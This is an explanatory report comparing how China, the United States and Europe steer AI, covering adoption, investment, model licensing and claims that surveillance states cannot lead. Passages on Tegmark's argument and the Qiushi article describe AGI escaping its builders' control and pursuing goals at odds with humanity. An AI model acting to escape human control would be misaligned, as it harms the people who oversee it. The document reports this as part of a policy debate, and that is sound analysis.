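# Can one country secure the lead in AI? China's state-directed approach and Western approaches compared

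## What leading in AI means, and how the rivalry began

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks normally requiring human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or writing a program. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the most capable systems, and for most of a decade American politicians and executives have described the two countries as racing each other. This raises two questions: whether one country can get ahead in AI and stay there, and whether it matters if that country uses AI to control its own people.

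People ask about control because of China. In its national AI plan of July 2017, the State Council, China's cabinet, listed "maintaining social stability" among the uses of AI, alongside health care, schools and pensions (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017). The contrast with the West is less clear than it first looks, because Western police forces also buy facial recognition and Western governments differ in their policies.

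Being "ahead" in AI can mean different things, so a country can be winning one contest and losing another. In *6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026), AI policy researcher Lennart Heim says that people have many ideas of what companies and governments are racing towards: putting AI to work across the economy, building robots, or creating a human-like general intelligence.

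### Four kinds of leadership

Most headlines about the race concern the best models. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI system, and a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Researchers give models the same tests and often express the gap as the number of months a Chinese model needs to reach a level that an American one has already reached. Dan Wang, writing in November 2026 in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, put the American lead at six to nine months. But one country can have the best single model while the other has more good ones, so the comparison also depends on what is measured. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) counts three leading labs at the frontier in the United States and a changing group of dozens of strong labs in China.

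Compute is the computing power, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. It is an input to AI rather than a result, but Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, told Ostrovsky that it is arguably the biggest single driver of progress. Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Data centres also need electricity, and China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with roughly 200 in the United States. This extra capacity does little for Chinese labs for now, because they are short of chips rather than power, but it would help them a great deal if they could get the chips.

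A country can lead in AI in one sense and trail in another, and the plainest example is breadth of use, meaning how widely people and firms work with AI. The United States has the strongest models, but it ranked 21st in the world by use in the first quarter of 2026. According to Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), 31.3 percent of Americans aged 15 to 64 had used a generative AI product, meaning one that produces text, images or code on request. In the United Arab Emirates, which has no frontier model of its own, 70.1 percent had. The American share rose to 33.0 percent in the second quarter but the rank did not change, according to an update reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *微软报告* (2026). Low rural use is part of the reason for the American ranking. Use averages 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties and 16.2 percent in rural ones, according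 to Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven*.

China's place in this ranking is much harder to determine. Microsoft put Chinese use at 16.4 percent, or about 160 million people in a working-age population of a little under a billion. The China Internet Network Information Center counted more than 700 million users by the end of June 2026, a penetration rate above 50 percent, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026). The three months between the two counts cannot explain a fourfold difference.

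Microsoft starts from data sent back by its own products, then adjusts for the devices and operating systems people use in each country. That adjustment probably has to be largest in China, where so much use runs through domestic phone apps. Microsoft's figure for China rose by only 0.1 of a percentage point in the quarter, the smallest rise of any economy it lists, and it seems more likely that Microsoft is missing some use than that growth has stalled. The official count is also weak, because it comes from a state that promotes adoption as policy and Xinhua didn't define "user". The true number is probably well above Microsoft's, but depending on which published figure is used, China's rate of use is either half the American rate or comfortably above it.

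Another measure of leadership is how widely a country's models are used abroad. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Chinese models also took the top six places on one global usage ranking, as Yicai Global's *China's AI Users Top 700 Million as Adoption Rate Exceeds 50%* reports. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, prefers to count revenue, because people pay for what they find useful. By that measure the Americans look far stronger. Ostrovsky compared OpenAI's annualised revenue of more than $20 billion in late 2025 with the $22 billion of Alibaba's entire cloud division, of which AI models are only a part. However, revenue reflects little of the use of models that their makers give away.

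A country leads in rules and standards when other countries model their laws on its own, or when engineers elsewhere build to its specifications. A government can have influence here without a frontier model, as the European Union does through its AI law. The United States has begun writing standards for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Nobody has a good measure of this kind of leadership, and people tend simply to assert that it is important. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who wrote that the real threat to AI safety was any country other than the United States setting the global standard.

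People who call themselves hawks on China can want opposite laws, depending on which of these yardsticks they use. David Sacks, as White House adviser on AI, said that winning means "the world runs on the American technology stack", meaning American chips, software and models. On that view, selling American chips to China extends American leadership because Chinese developers come to depend on American hardware. Someone who thinks leadership means having the best model would say the same sale undermines it.

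### Narrow systems and general-purpose models

A facial recognition system is narrow, meaning it is built for one job. Engineers start with a neural network, which is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and many photographs labelled to show who is in them. They adjust the parameters until the network turns two pictures of the same person into nearly the same list of numbers, and pictures of different people into clearly different lists. When a street camera captures a face, the system computes its list, compares it with those in a database and reports a match if two are close enough. The system cannot summarise a contract, because it has no way to take in text.

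A general-purpose language model is built differently. Its developers train a network on an enormous quantity of text to predict each word, or fragment of a word, from those before it. The text includes physics papers, court rulings, computer code and gossip, and a network that predicts all of it well must encode a good deal about the world. The same model can therefore translate, tutor, write programs and draft speeches without separate training for each. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems, and many connect it to other software so that it can act as an agent.

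Much of the dispute about China is over whether strength in narrow AI carries over to general AI. Money from government contracts, engineers who have trained large networks, and firms' experience of running them at scale plausibly do carry over. The data mostly do not, since a billion labelled faces do not help a model learn to write code. A frontier language model also demands compute and research talent that a police force cannot supply, even if it can provide the faces, cameras and budget for a recognition system.

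In 2017, China's State Council described the country as leading the world in voice and visual recognition, but said in the next paragraph that it lacked major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Governments are quicker to boast than to admit weaknesses, so the admission deserves more trust than the claim. In 2017, then, a country could excel at recognition and still be weak in the foundations of the field. The assessment predates ChatGPT by five years, and Chinese labs now build language models that trail the American ones by months.

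Americans have also blurred the distinction. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, told the US Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors, according to Transformer. That may have been true of facial recognition, but extending the claim to AI as a whole requires further argument.

It is easier to see how general-purpose AI improves surveillance than the reverse. A model that can read any text can read intercepted messages, and one that interprets images can describe what a camera records. A state that is good at general-purpose AI can therefore expect to get better at surveillance, whether or not surveillance helped it build that AI.

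### AGI, open weights, arms races and security dilemmas

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Chinese term, 通用人工智能, translates more literally as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", as Transformer points out, and suggests a turning point in history less strongly. Quotations from Chinese documents therefore need care, because a Chinese official who writes the term may have in mind a versatile tool for many industries, while an American who reads it translated as "AGI" may picture a race to build a machine that outdoes humanity.

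The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, called weights, so that anyone can run or adapt it. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. According to Brookings, most leading Chinese models are open and most of the top American ones are closed. Weights cannot be withdrawn once published, and publishing them makes it harder to say which country leads. Airbnb, an American company, relies heavily on Alibaba's open model Qwen for its customer service agent. In that case China leads in supplying the model, but an American firm benefits from using it.

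An arms race is a contest in which rival states build up military power in response to each other. Firms competing for customers are not in an arms race, even if the competition is fierce and they come from rival countries. The term fits AI only to the extent that armies use AI and governments promote it for that reason.

A security dilemma is a situation in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make its rival less safe and prompt the rival to respond. For example, Washington limits the sale of advanced chips to China so that China cannot use them to overtake the United States. This leaves China vulnerable to a foreign government's decisions, so Beijing promotes its own chip industry and has even restricted imports of Nvidia chips that Washington had agreed to allow. A stronger Chinese chip industry then gives Washington something new to fear. The term "dilemma" fits only if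 both governments mainly want to be safe. If one of them wants to dominate, the other's fears are correct and restraint would be a mistake. Much of the disagreement over AI is about which description fits.

### A short timeline

- July 2017: China's State Council issued its AI plan, with the aim of making China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Transformer traces American fears of losing an AI race to that year.
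- October 2022: The Biden administration imposed the first broad controls on China's access to advanced chips and the equipment that makes them. It tightened the limits on chips in 2023.
- November 2022: OpenAI, a company in San Francisco, released ChatGPT and brought general-purpose language models to the public.
- January 2025: DeepSeek, a little-known firm in Hangzhou, released its model R1 on the day of Donald Trump's inauguration. Many experts had thought that China lacked the chips, talent and computing power to keep up, as SAN's *The US is winning the AI race* recalls. Investors cut about $1 trillion from the value of American technology shares.
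- July 2025: The Trump administration published an action plan that, as DW quotes it, placed the United States "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.
- September 2026: Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, in Washington for a summit that Dominican Republic Post's *China vs US* (2026) had announced for the 24th. The two met again in Shenzhen in November.

### Four positions

People who argue about this rivalry broadly hold one or more of four positions. Some say a state that uses AI mainly to watch and control its population cannot lead in building AI that benefits people, because fear and censorship stifle invention. Others, including Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, want democracies to reach the most powerful AI first and keep the lead, because an authoritarian state that got there first could dominate everyone else. Critics of both views say the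 race is largely a Western story that benefits the companies telling it and is wrong about China's aims. A fourth group thinks a race would endanger the winner too, because the haste needed to win would leave it with systems it could not reliably control.

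## How China, the United States and Europe steer AI

People usually call China's approach to AI "state-directed" and the United States' "market-led". These labels describe fairly accurately who sets goals, but less accurately who builds the models, because private firms do most of that in both countries. Since June 2026, the labels have also been misleading about who decides whether a powerful American model can go on sale.

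### Goals

In its 2017 plan, China's State Council aimed for the country to keep pace with the most advanced countries in AI by 2020, lead the world in some technologies and applications by 2025, and become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to DigiChina's translation, the core AI industry was to exceed 150 billion yuan in 2020, 400 billion in 2025 and 1 trillion (about $140 billion) in 2030, with related industries roughly ten times as large. The Council also listed "market-dominant" among the plan's basic principles, meaning that companies would choose the technical approach while the government would plan, support and regulate.

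In August 2025 China's State Council issued "AI Plus", a programme mainly intended to get people and firms to use AI. It covers science, industry, consumption, livelihoods, governance and global cooperation, including uses such as crop breeding, elder care and early warning for the police. The Council wants the "penetration rate" of new smart devices and AI agents to pass 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025), a translation by a research centre at Georgetown University. The Council did not say what these are percentages of. Its examples of smart devices include cars, phones, home appliances and watches, so China could get a long way towards 90 percent because people replace their old phones.

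The 15th Five-Year Plan, which China adopted in March 2026, extends AI Plus to 2030. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, writing in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), counted 52 mentions of AI, against six in the 2021 plan. The plan's table of headline indicators has no figure for AI itself. The closest is core digital industries' share of GDP, which planners want to raise from 10.5 percent in 2024 to 12.5 percent in 2030. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)* shows that this figure is marked "anticipatory", meaning an expectation rather than an obligation. Forest cover and grain capacity, by contrast, have binding targets. The plan also mentions exploring "pathways towards general AI", but much more of the text concerns factories, hospitals, schools and government offices.

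The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 aims for global dominance. It is mostly a list of things for federal agencies to do or stop doing, and has no equivalent of China's adoption targets. Chorzempa found the two governments' plans strikingly similar in other ways. Both governments treat AI as crucial to strategic competition, want to speed up its development and spread, and favour open models despite the safety risks. He thinks they differ most over the role of the state. Washington's plan is largely about removing obstacles, while Beijing wants officials to help build a supply of chips, data and computing power that doesn't depend on the United States.

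The European Commission's 2025 plans are closer to China's AI Plus than to the American plan. They deal mainly with computing capacity and getting European industry and scientists to use AI.

### From a target in Beijing to spending in a province

Beijing relies on lower levels of government to carry out much of its policy. The State Council addressed AI Plus to every province and ministry, told them to adapt it to local conditions, and put the National Development and Reform Commission, the central planning agency, in charge of coordinating it. Government departments then wrote versions for the sectors they oversee. The planning commission and the energy agency promised research platforms and training bases for AI in energy, according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions of the National Development and Reform Commission* (2025). The version for factories includes selecting 1,000 "benchmark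 enterprises", according to CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*. Similarly, within five months of the 2017 national plan, the industry ministry issued its own three-year plan, which appears in DigiChina's *Translation* (2017).

Provincial officials can count progress toward a target such as 1,000 benchmark enterprises. Superiors rather than voters decide Chinese officials' promotions, so officials have good reason to produce projects their superiors can see. Companies in turn have good reason to present whatever they do as AI.

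Much of the money flows through government guidance funds, which are state-created investment funds that buy stakes in companies and are supposed both to make a profit and to serve state priorities. Between 2000 and 2023, such funds put an estimated $912 billion into Chinese companies, including $184 billion into AI companies, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). In March 2025, China announced a $138 billion national venture fund for AI and other advanced technologies. Robotics is one of the fund's main targets, according to *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan* (Chan, 2026), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Local governments have also helped set up laboratories where people operate robots by hand to produce training data.

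Chinese banks respond to the same signals. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute reported in the DigiChina forum that some large banks were aiming for about 30 percent growth in loans to innovative companies. Loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan, or roughly $500 billion, by the end of 2025. That total covers technology firms of all kinds, so AI companies received at most this much, and probably far less.

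Local competition gets things built quickly, but it also wastes a lot. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China described in the same forum how local governments raced to build data centres to meet digital targets, often without regard for the local power grid or demand. State-owned firms and government agencies added to the problem by running their own servers instead of renting from large cloud companies. China's rate of cloud use is about 28 percent, against roughly 60 percent in the United States. The waste matters more because chips are scarce. Many small data centres compete for the few advanced chips that China can get, and none can use them as efficiently as Alibaba or Huawei could.

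The central government is now trying to correct this. In its new five-year plan, it calls for "orderly" construction, nationwide monitoring of computing power, and a network that would send work to data centres with spare capacity. Local governments overshot Beijing's goal in ways nobody had planned, so the common picture of Beijing directing resources precisely to where they are needed is wrong, at least for data centres.

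### What the investment figures leave out

The most quoted comparison of American and Chinese spending comes from Stanford HAI. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. Europe received $20.9 billion, including $5.9 billion for the United Kingdom.

The figures come from Quid, a company that tracks deals such as venture capital rounds in AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million. They are a reasonable measure of how much outside investors put into AI companies, but a poor measure of how much a country spends on AI. Some of the results look doubtful. Few people who follow the field think Europe is ahead of China, yet by this count Europe attracts far more AI investment, and Britain had more newly funded AI companies in 2025 (172) than China did (161).

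One omission is Chinese state money, so Stanford HAI warns that its comparison probably understates China's total. The $184 billion from guidance funds covers 24 years, an average of less than $8 billion a year, though it was not spread evenly. Adding all of it to the private investment that Quid recorded in China from 2013 to 2025 gives about $316 billion, only slightly more than American AI companies raised in 2025 alone. Some of that money may also be counted twice, because state funds and private investors often join the same deals. Counting guidance funds therefore narrows the gap but still leaves it large.

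The other big omission is what large companies spend from their own funds. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Chan, more than twice the $285.9 billion of private investment in the whole United States in 2025. Alibaba plans to spend over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year, which is more than the $12.4 billion given for all private AI investment in China. Both private investment figures are therefore much too low as guides to what each country spends.

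Adding all these numbers together could count the same money twice. When investors fund a start-up that rents computers from Microsoft, the same dollars can appear first as private investment and later in Microsoft's budget for chips. The figures support the conclusion that American spending is many times larger than Chinese spending, but nobody has a reliable estimate of the ratio.

The US government's own spending is small next to this. Stanford HAI found that federal agencies awarded about $20.4 billion in AI grants and contracts between 2013 and 2024, more than three quarters of it in grants. Even Stargate, a data centre project that President Trump helped launch at the White House in January 2025, gets its money from OpenAI, SoftBank and other companies, which said they would invest between $100 billion and $500 billion by 2029.

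Europe has less private money, so its governments try to attract more. The Commission's InvestAI plan of February 2025 aims to raise €200 billion, including €20 billion for "gigafactories", which are very large data centres for training models. Most of the €200 billion is supposed to come from private investors, so the full amount is not guaranteed. Public efforts have helped increase the number of state-backed AI supercomputers in Europe and Central Asia from 3 in 2018 to 44 in 2025. North America has 41 and China 85, but these counts don't measure computing power, and one large American company can own more of it than many of these machines provide combined.

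### Governments as customers

A government can also steer AI through what it buys. In AI Plus, the State Council told officials to make full use of procurement, and China's planners want agencies to buy more domestic technology and to pay for computing services. A government contract brings a young company revenue and shows banks and guidance funds that the company has official approval.

Alongside its Action Plan, the Trump administration ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Washington is therefore also using its money to influence the political content of models' output. The pressure is much weaker than in China, because a company that ignores the American order loses some federal customers but can still sell to everyone else.

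Another order from the same day has the government help sell American AI abroad, which is industrial policy just as it would be if China did it. Groups of American companies can propose packages of chips, data centres, models and applications for foreign buyers, and the Commerce Department chooses which packages get diplomatic support and help with financing.

### Permission to release a model

Since August 2023, China has required companies to register public AI services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued the rules with six other agencies. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in China, but exempt research and systems that a company uses only internally.

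In China, a developer whose service could influence public opinion has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the regulator. The content has to reflect "core socialist values". In February 2024 the national cybersecurity standards committee explained how companies should check this. A developer keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 percent of the answers in a sample must be acceptable. The tests also include questions the model should refuse to answer and others it should not refuse, so that developers can't pass with a model that avoids every difficult subject. The regulator's provincial office also tests the model before the national office registers it.

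*Competing Values Will Shape US-China AI Race*, a Biden-era comparison by the American think tank Third Way, quotes Matt Sheehan's judgement that "information control is a central goal" of these rules. That seems right, but the rules also cover copyright, privacy and discrimination, and since 2025 China has required companies to label AI-generated content. In AI Plus, the State Council told officials to "optimize" registration, which suggests that it plans to make the process smoother rather than abolish it.

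Counting laws does not capture how China steers AI, because its regulators can issue binding rules without a new law. Stanford HAI found that China passed one AI-related law between 2016 and 2025, while the United States passed 25. Chinese regulators can also change course quickly. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, argues in the DigiChina forum that this often helps companies. Officials tolerate a new technology until it causes visible trouble, or they clear a legal path for it, as they did for driverless taxis, which now operate in more than 20 Chinese cities, compared with six in the United States. But Zhang also points out that sudden changes frighten investors. The best-known example began in 2020, when Beijing stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised regulators. The crackdown that followed cut the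 value of Chinese technology companies by $1.1 trillion, according to Third Way.

The United States seemed to be moving in the opposite direction in 2025. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI safety, which had made developers of advanced models report to the government. Congress passed no general AI law, so the states wrote their own, enacting 150 AI-related bills that year. California now makes large developers disclose their safety procedures and report incidents. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states with burdensome ones.

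Then, in June 2026, the federal government became directly involved in model releases. Trump issued an executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it does not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls, which limit what companies can supply to foreigners, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

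*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) concluded that this amounts to a licensing system in practice. That seems right, because a company that has seen the government take a competitor's best products off the market has little real choice about granting early access, even if the request is formally voluntary. Officials would not disclose how the system works, according to *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026).

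American practice now resembles Chinese registration in that a company may need the government's consent before it sells a model. It is still much narrower, because the American interventions have affected a few of the strongest models, while China's rules cover every generative AI service for the public and include political content. But American developers find it harder to prepare, because they have to guess what officials will object to, while Chinese developers can read the requirements.

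The European Union took a third approach and sorted AI by how it could harm people. Its AI Act has four levels:

- **Unacceptable risk.** The Act bans a short list of uses, such as software that reads employees' emotions at work.
- **High risk.** Companies can sell AI for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or medical devices, but they have to manage risks, document how the system works and make sure that people can oversee it.
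- **Transparency risk.** Chatbots have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, and companies have to label deepfakes.
- **Minimal risk.** Spam filters, video games and most other software face no new duties.

General-purpose models did not fit this scheme, because the same model can write poems and screen job applicants, so lawmakers added separate duties for their developers. All developers of these models must publish some information about training data and respect copyright. Developers of the most powerful models must also test for serious risks and report incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if it was trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Developers do not need approval from European officials before releasing a model.

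The bans took effect in February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025. The EU's reputation as the strictest regulator rests largely on the high-risk duties, most of which were due in August 2026. In November 2025, after complaints that companies could not be ready in time, the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as medical devices.

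The United Kingdom, which is outside the EU, chose in 2023 to have its existing regulators oversee AI instead of writing one general law. It has spent more on public AI contracts than its neighbours, with $1.6 billion between 2013 and 2024 compared with $505 million in Germany, according to Stanford HAI. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models with their developers' cooperation.

### Who decides what

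China's approach looks most state-directed when Beijing makes companies act against their own commercial interests. For example, it limits imports of Nvidia chips, even though Chinese labs badly want them and the domestic ones are worse. Washington has never told American labs to train on inferior chips in the national interest. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency, calls China an "engineering state" and the United States a "lawyerly society". He thinks the heads of Chinese labs can never forget what happened to Jack Ma, while American entrepreneurs trust lawyers to protect their inventions and wealth.

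The label "state-directed" explains much less about where Chinese AI came from. As Triolo and Goodrich (2018) pointed out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead*, soon after the 2017 plan appeared, Chinese technology giants had invested heavily in AI well before the government set any targets. The state was largely following its companies in that period.

Beijing still depends on leading companies. Its new five-year plan promises them more freedom to choose technical approaches, partners and how to spend money on state research projects. Ben Murphy of CSET, writing in the DigiChina forum, reads this as a tacit admission of failure. Chinese scientists make many of their discoveries in state universities and institutes, and commercial companies often never use them. Beijing has made the same promise in two successive plans, which suggests that it cannot direct innovation at will.

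It is also hard to know how far the plans explain Chinese labs' focus on cheap, efficient models. This focus suits a government that wants AI in every factory, but the labs would probably have it anyway because they lack the chips and money to copy the American approach. Brookings names both policy and necessity as causes, and no one has found a good way to separate them.

### Did the plans meet their targets?

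China's planners have met some of the targets that can be checked. The previous five-year plan aimed for core digital industries to make up 10 percent of GDP by 2025, and the government reported 10.5 percent a year early. The 2017 plan called for a first set of AI regulations by 2025, and China had one by 2023. It also called for some world-leading applications by 2025. China's open models, which lead in downloads, are a plausible example. Robotics is another, since Stanford HAI reports that China installed 54 percent of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, although that figure doesn't show who developed the robots.

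China has had less success with high-end chips, which the State Council named as a weakness in 2017 and which are still the country's main one. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of the country's AI chips in 2025, according to Chan, up from a tenth or less before 2023, but their chips still perform well below Nvidia's. Most of that growth came after the United States restricted chip sales to China, so American policy is partly responsible for it.

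China's planners did not foresee that language models would become the most important AI technology. Their research priorities in 2017 included "swarm intelligence" and "cross-media" computing. They also mentioned machines that understand natural language, but an American company turned language models into a mass product five years later. Hardly anyone else foresaw this, but it suggests that a plan is more useful for spreading an existing technology than for finding the next one.

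It is too early to judge AI Plus, because its first deadline is 2027. By mid-2026, more than half the population used generative AI, according to official figures, but the target is for devices and agents, and the government has not published a method for measuring it. The 2030 goal of becoming a "primary AI innovation center" is vaguer. The State Council never defined that phrase, so Chinese officials can choose how to measure success on everything except the industry's size in yuan.

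## The case that a surveillance state cannot lead

Some people expect China to miss its 2030 goal however much it spends. They argue that a ruling party whose first concern is staying in power will buy AI for surveillance, hold back AI that might produce forbidden opinions, and scare off the inventors it needs. Even if China did come out ahead, they add, it would only have a better tool for controlling its population.

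This position combines four arguments. Three of them, about state demand, censorship and invention, predict that Chinese AI will be weaker than American AI. The fourth, about control, concerns how the state will use AI. These are separate questions, because a state could build the best model in the world and use it for repression, or trail by years and use its models mostly to diagnose illness. A strong Chinese model is therefore evidence against the first three arguments but not the fourth, and proof that China uses AI for repression would not show that its engineers are falling behind.

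### Cameras and government money

A 2021 column in The Japan Times opens by describing a short film by CGTN, a Chinese state broadcaster. In the film, cameras in Shenzhen record jaywalkers, and the authorities identify and publicly shame them within moments. CGTN wanted to show how advanced Chinese AI was, but the columnist saw "a narrowly deployed means of domestic control".

The Chinese state is a big customer for AI. A vice president of iFlytek, a speech recognition company, said that half of the company's $1 billion in annual revenue came from the Chinese government, according to the Los Angeles Times (2023). Dependence on government revenue gives a company good reason to put its best engineers on the problems officials want solved, and students good reason to learn the skills it hires for.

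In *The AGI Race Between the US and China Doesn't Exist*, a post on LessWrong, an online forum about AI risk, Eva_B (2023) thought this had already shaped Chinese research. Eva_B wrote that Chinese researchers produced a disproportionate share of the highly cited papers on surveillance and computer vision, while Americans published more of the leading papers on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. These categories overlap, however, because modern facial recognition uses deep learning.

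In *China Won't Win the Race for AI Dominance* (2020), the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne argued that data rarely solve any problem except the one people collected them for. Footage of pedestrians, for example, does not help anyone discover a drug. They were replying to Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, who had argued that China's huge stock of data gave it an advantage, and to the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison, who had said the same of its surveillance.

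Frey and Osborne also thought plentiful data could do harm, as oil can in a country that neglects its other industries. In the early twentieth century, electric cars looked more promising than petrol cars until large oil discoveries helped petrol cars overtake them. Frey and Osborne feared that abundant data would similarly tie developers to methods that need a lot of it, when the real breakthrough would be a machine that learns from little data.

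This forecast now looks wrong. OpenAI had described GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, three weeks before the article appeared. Language models then improved for years, largely because developers trained them on more text with more compute. But the article's narrower point about surveillance data still holds.

The argument about state demand is weakest where it assumes that money spent on cameras is lost to everything else. That would be true if China had a fixed number of AI engineers, but government contracts can also pay to train new ones and keep young companies alive until they find other customers. The Los Angeles Times describes state cash as buoying the Chinese industry, and *AI-tocracy*, an economics study, found that police contracts helped facial recognition companies develop commercial software too. The Japan Times columnist calls China an AI superpower and does not claim that it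 cannot lead. The column warns that both countries could start an arms race by overestimating each other.

### Output that the Party cannot control

The argument about censorship starts from the fact that a language model composes each answer afresh, so its developer cannot review everything it will write and delete the dangerous parts in advance. Eva_B pointed out that nobody knew how to make a model reliably avoid a subject, so a capable model would sooner or later mention a censored subject such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. Since the Communist Party already punished internet companies for what their users posted, it would punish AI companies for what their models wrote. Companies would protect themselves by weakening their models or letting few people use them.

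*The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (2023), a Foreign Affairs article by Helen Toner of CSET, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding, added evidence for this argument. The three compared the available methods of restraining a model to sledgehammers rather than scalpels. Officials are sensitive about many subjects, including the health of the economy, the war in Ukraine and the definition of democracy, so a developer who blocks them all also blocks many ordinary questions. A Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that the country's models could not count to ten, because eight and nine together suggest 1989. Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, gave canned answers about Xi Jinping and struggled with basic maths and translation, although censorship is unlikely to explain its weakness at maths.

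Chinese researchers told Toner, Xiao and Ding that their models were at least two or three years behind the best American ones. The three compared Chinese labs to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who would slow down if the leaders did. They wanted to persuade Americans that Washington could regulate AI without handing the lead to China, but acknowledged that Chinese developers might yet start to make better progress. Their claim about obstacles in 2023 is narrower than Eva_B's claim about what the Chinese system could ever permit.

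That stronger claim depends on the Party tolerating almost no mistakes. Eva_B relied on draft rules from April 2023, which banned "subversion of state power" in AI-generated content, and concluded that they would prohibit powerful models altogether. But the final rules exempted research, and a model can pass the required tests despite some unacceptable answers, so Chinese regulators evidently decided to tolerate a few failures. A company can also run a separate filter over a model's answers, which blocks some replies but leaves the model as capable as before.

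### Tegmark's argument about control

Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, thinks the Party has a much bigger reason for caution than embarrassing answers. He expects AGI to escape the control of whoever builds it. In the comments on his essay *The Hopium Wars* (2024), he wrote that the Party has no interest in disempowering itself by letting a Chinese company build AGI. He told the American broadcaster CNBC that this would be true "even if the U.S. didn't exist".

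Tegmark supports this with a story he heard from Elon Musk, reported in Newsio's *China's AI balancing act*, a reprint of the CNBC report. Musk said he had met senior Chinese officials in early 2023 and warned them that a superintelligence, rather than the Communist Party, would end up controlling China. According to Tegmark, the officials reacted strongly, and China issued its first AI regulations within a month.

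The story is second-hand, and the timing proves little. Toner, Xiao and Ding noted that rules covering online services that use generative AI had already come into force in January 2023, so the rules that followed the meeting were not the first. The later rules also dealt mainly with content, data and privacy, whereas one would expect rules prompted by the meeting to focus on the danger of AI overthrowing the government.

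Tegmark's reasoning also isn't specific to surveillance states. In *The Hopium Wars* he makes the same argument about the United States, whose government would lose its power to an uncontrollable machine. If he is right, both governments should stop their companies from building AGI, and China's political system matters only if the Party guards its power more jealously than the US government does.

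Leaders also have to believe the danger is real before it can deter them. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China told CNBC that she wouldn't count on the Party holding back. People had made similar predictions about the internet, she said, and "they all proved to be false". She expected China to try to dominate AGI while limiting what the technology could do at home. Her reply works well against the argument about censorship, because the Party learned to censor the internet while building an enormous industry on it. It is weaker against Tegmark's argument, since domestic regulations would not restrain a machine that nobody can control. But the Party could mistakenly believe that they would, in which case his argument would explain why it shouldn't build AGI without showing that it won't.

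Chinese officials worry that AI could threaten the Party. *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact* (The News International, 2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September 2026 that AI could endanger the Party's hold on power. However, Chen was mostly concerned with what people might do with AI. *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that Chen's essay put deepfakes and influence operations first and cyberattacks second, and did not mention human extinction. A government with those fears is likely to want tighter control of AI, and perhaps wider use of it by the police, but it has no obvious reason to give up on powerful models.

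Two months later an article in the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, came closer to Tegmark's view. It warned that in an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, AI could develop goals at odds with people's and threaten human survival. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the article did not call for a slowdown, and that the Chinese lab Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training".

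### Fear and invention

The idea that autocracy stifles invention long predates the debate about AI. Its best-known modern version comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in their 2012 book *Why Nations Fail*. They call institutions "extractive" when a small elite uses them to take wealth from everyone else, and "inclusive" when most people can own property, start businesses and keep what they earn. Under extractive institutions, people have less reason to invent because someone powerful may take the proceeds. Rulers also have reason to block new technologies, which can enrich people outside the elite and make the elite's own businesses obsolete.

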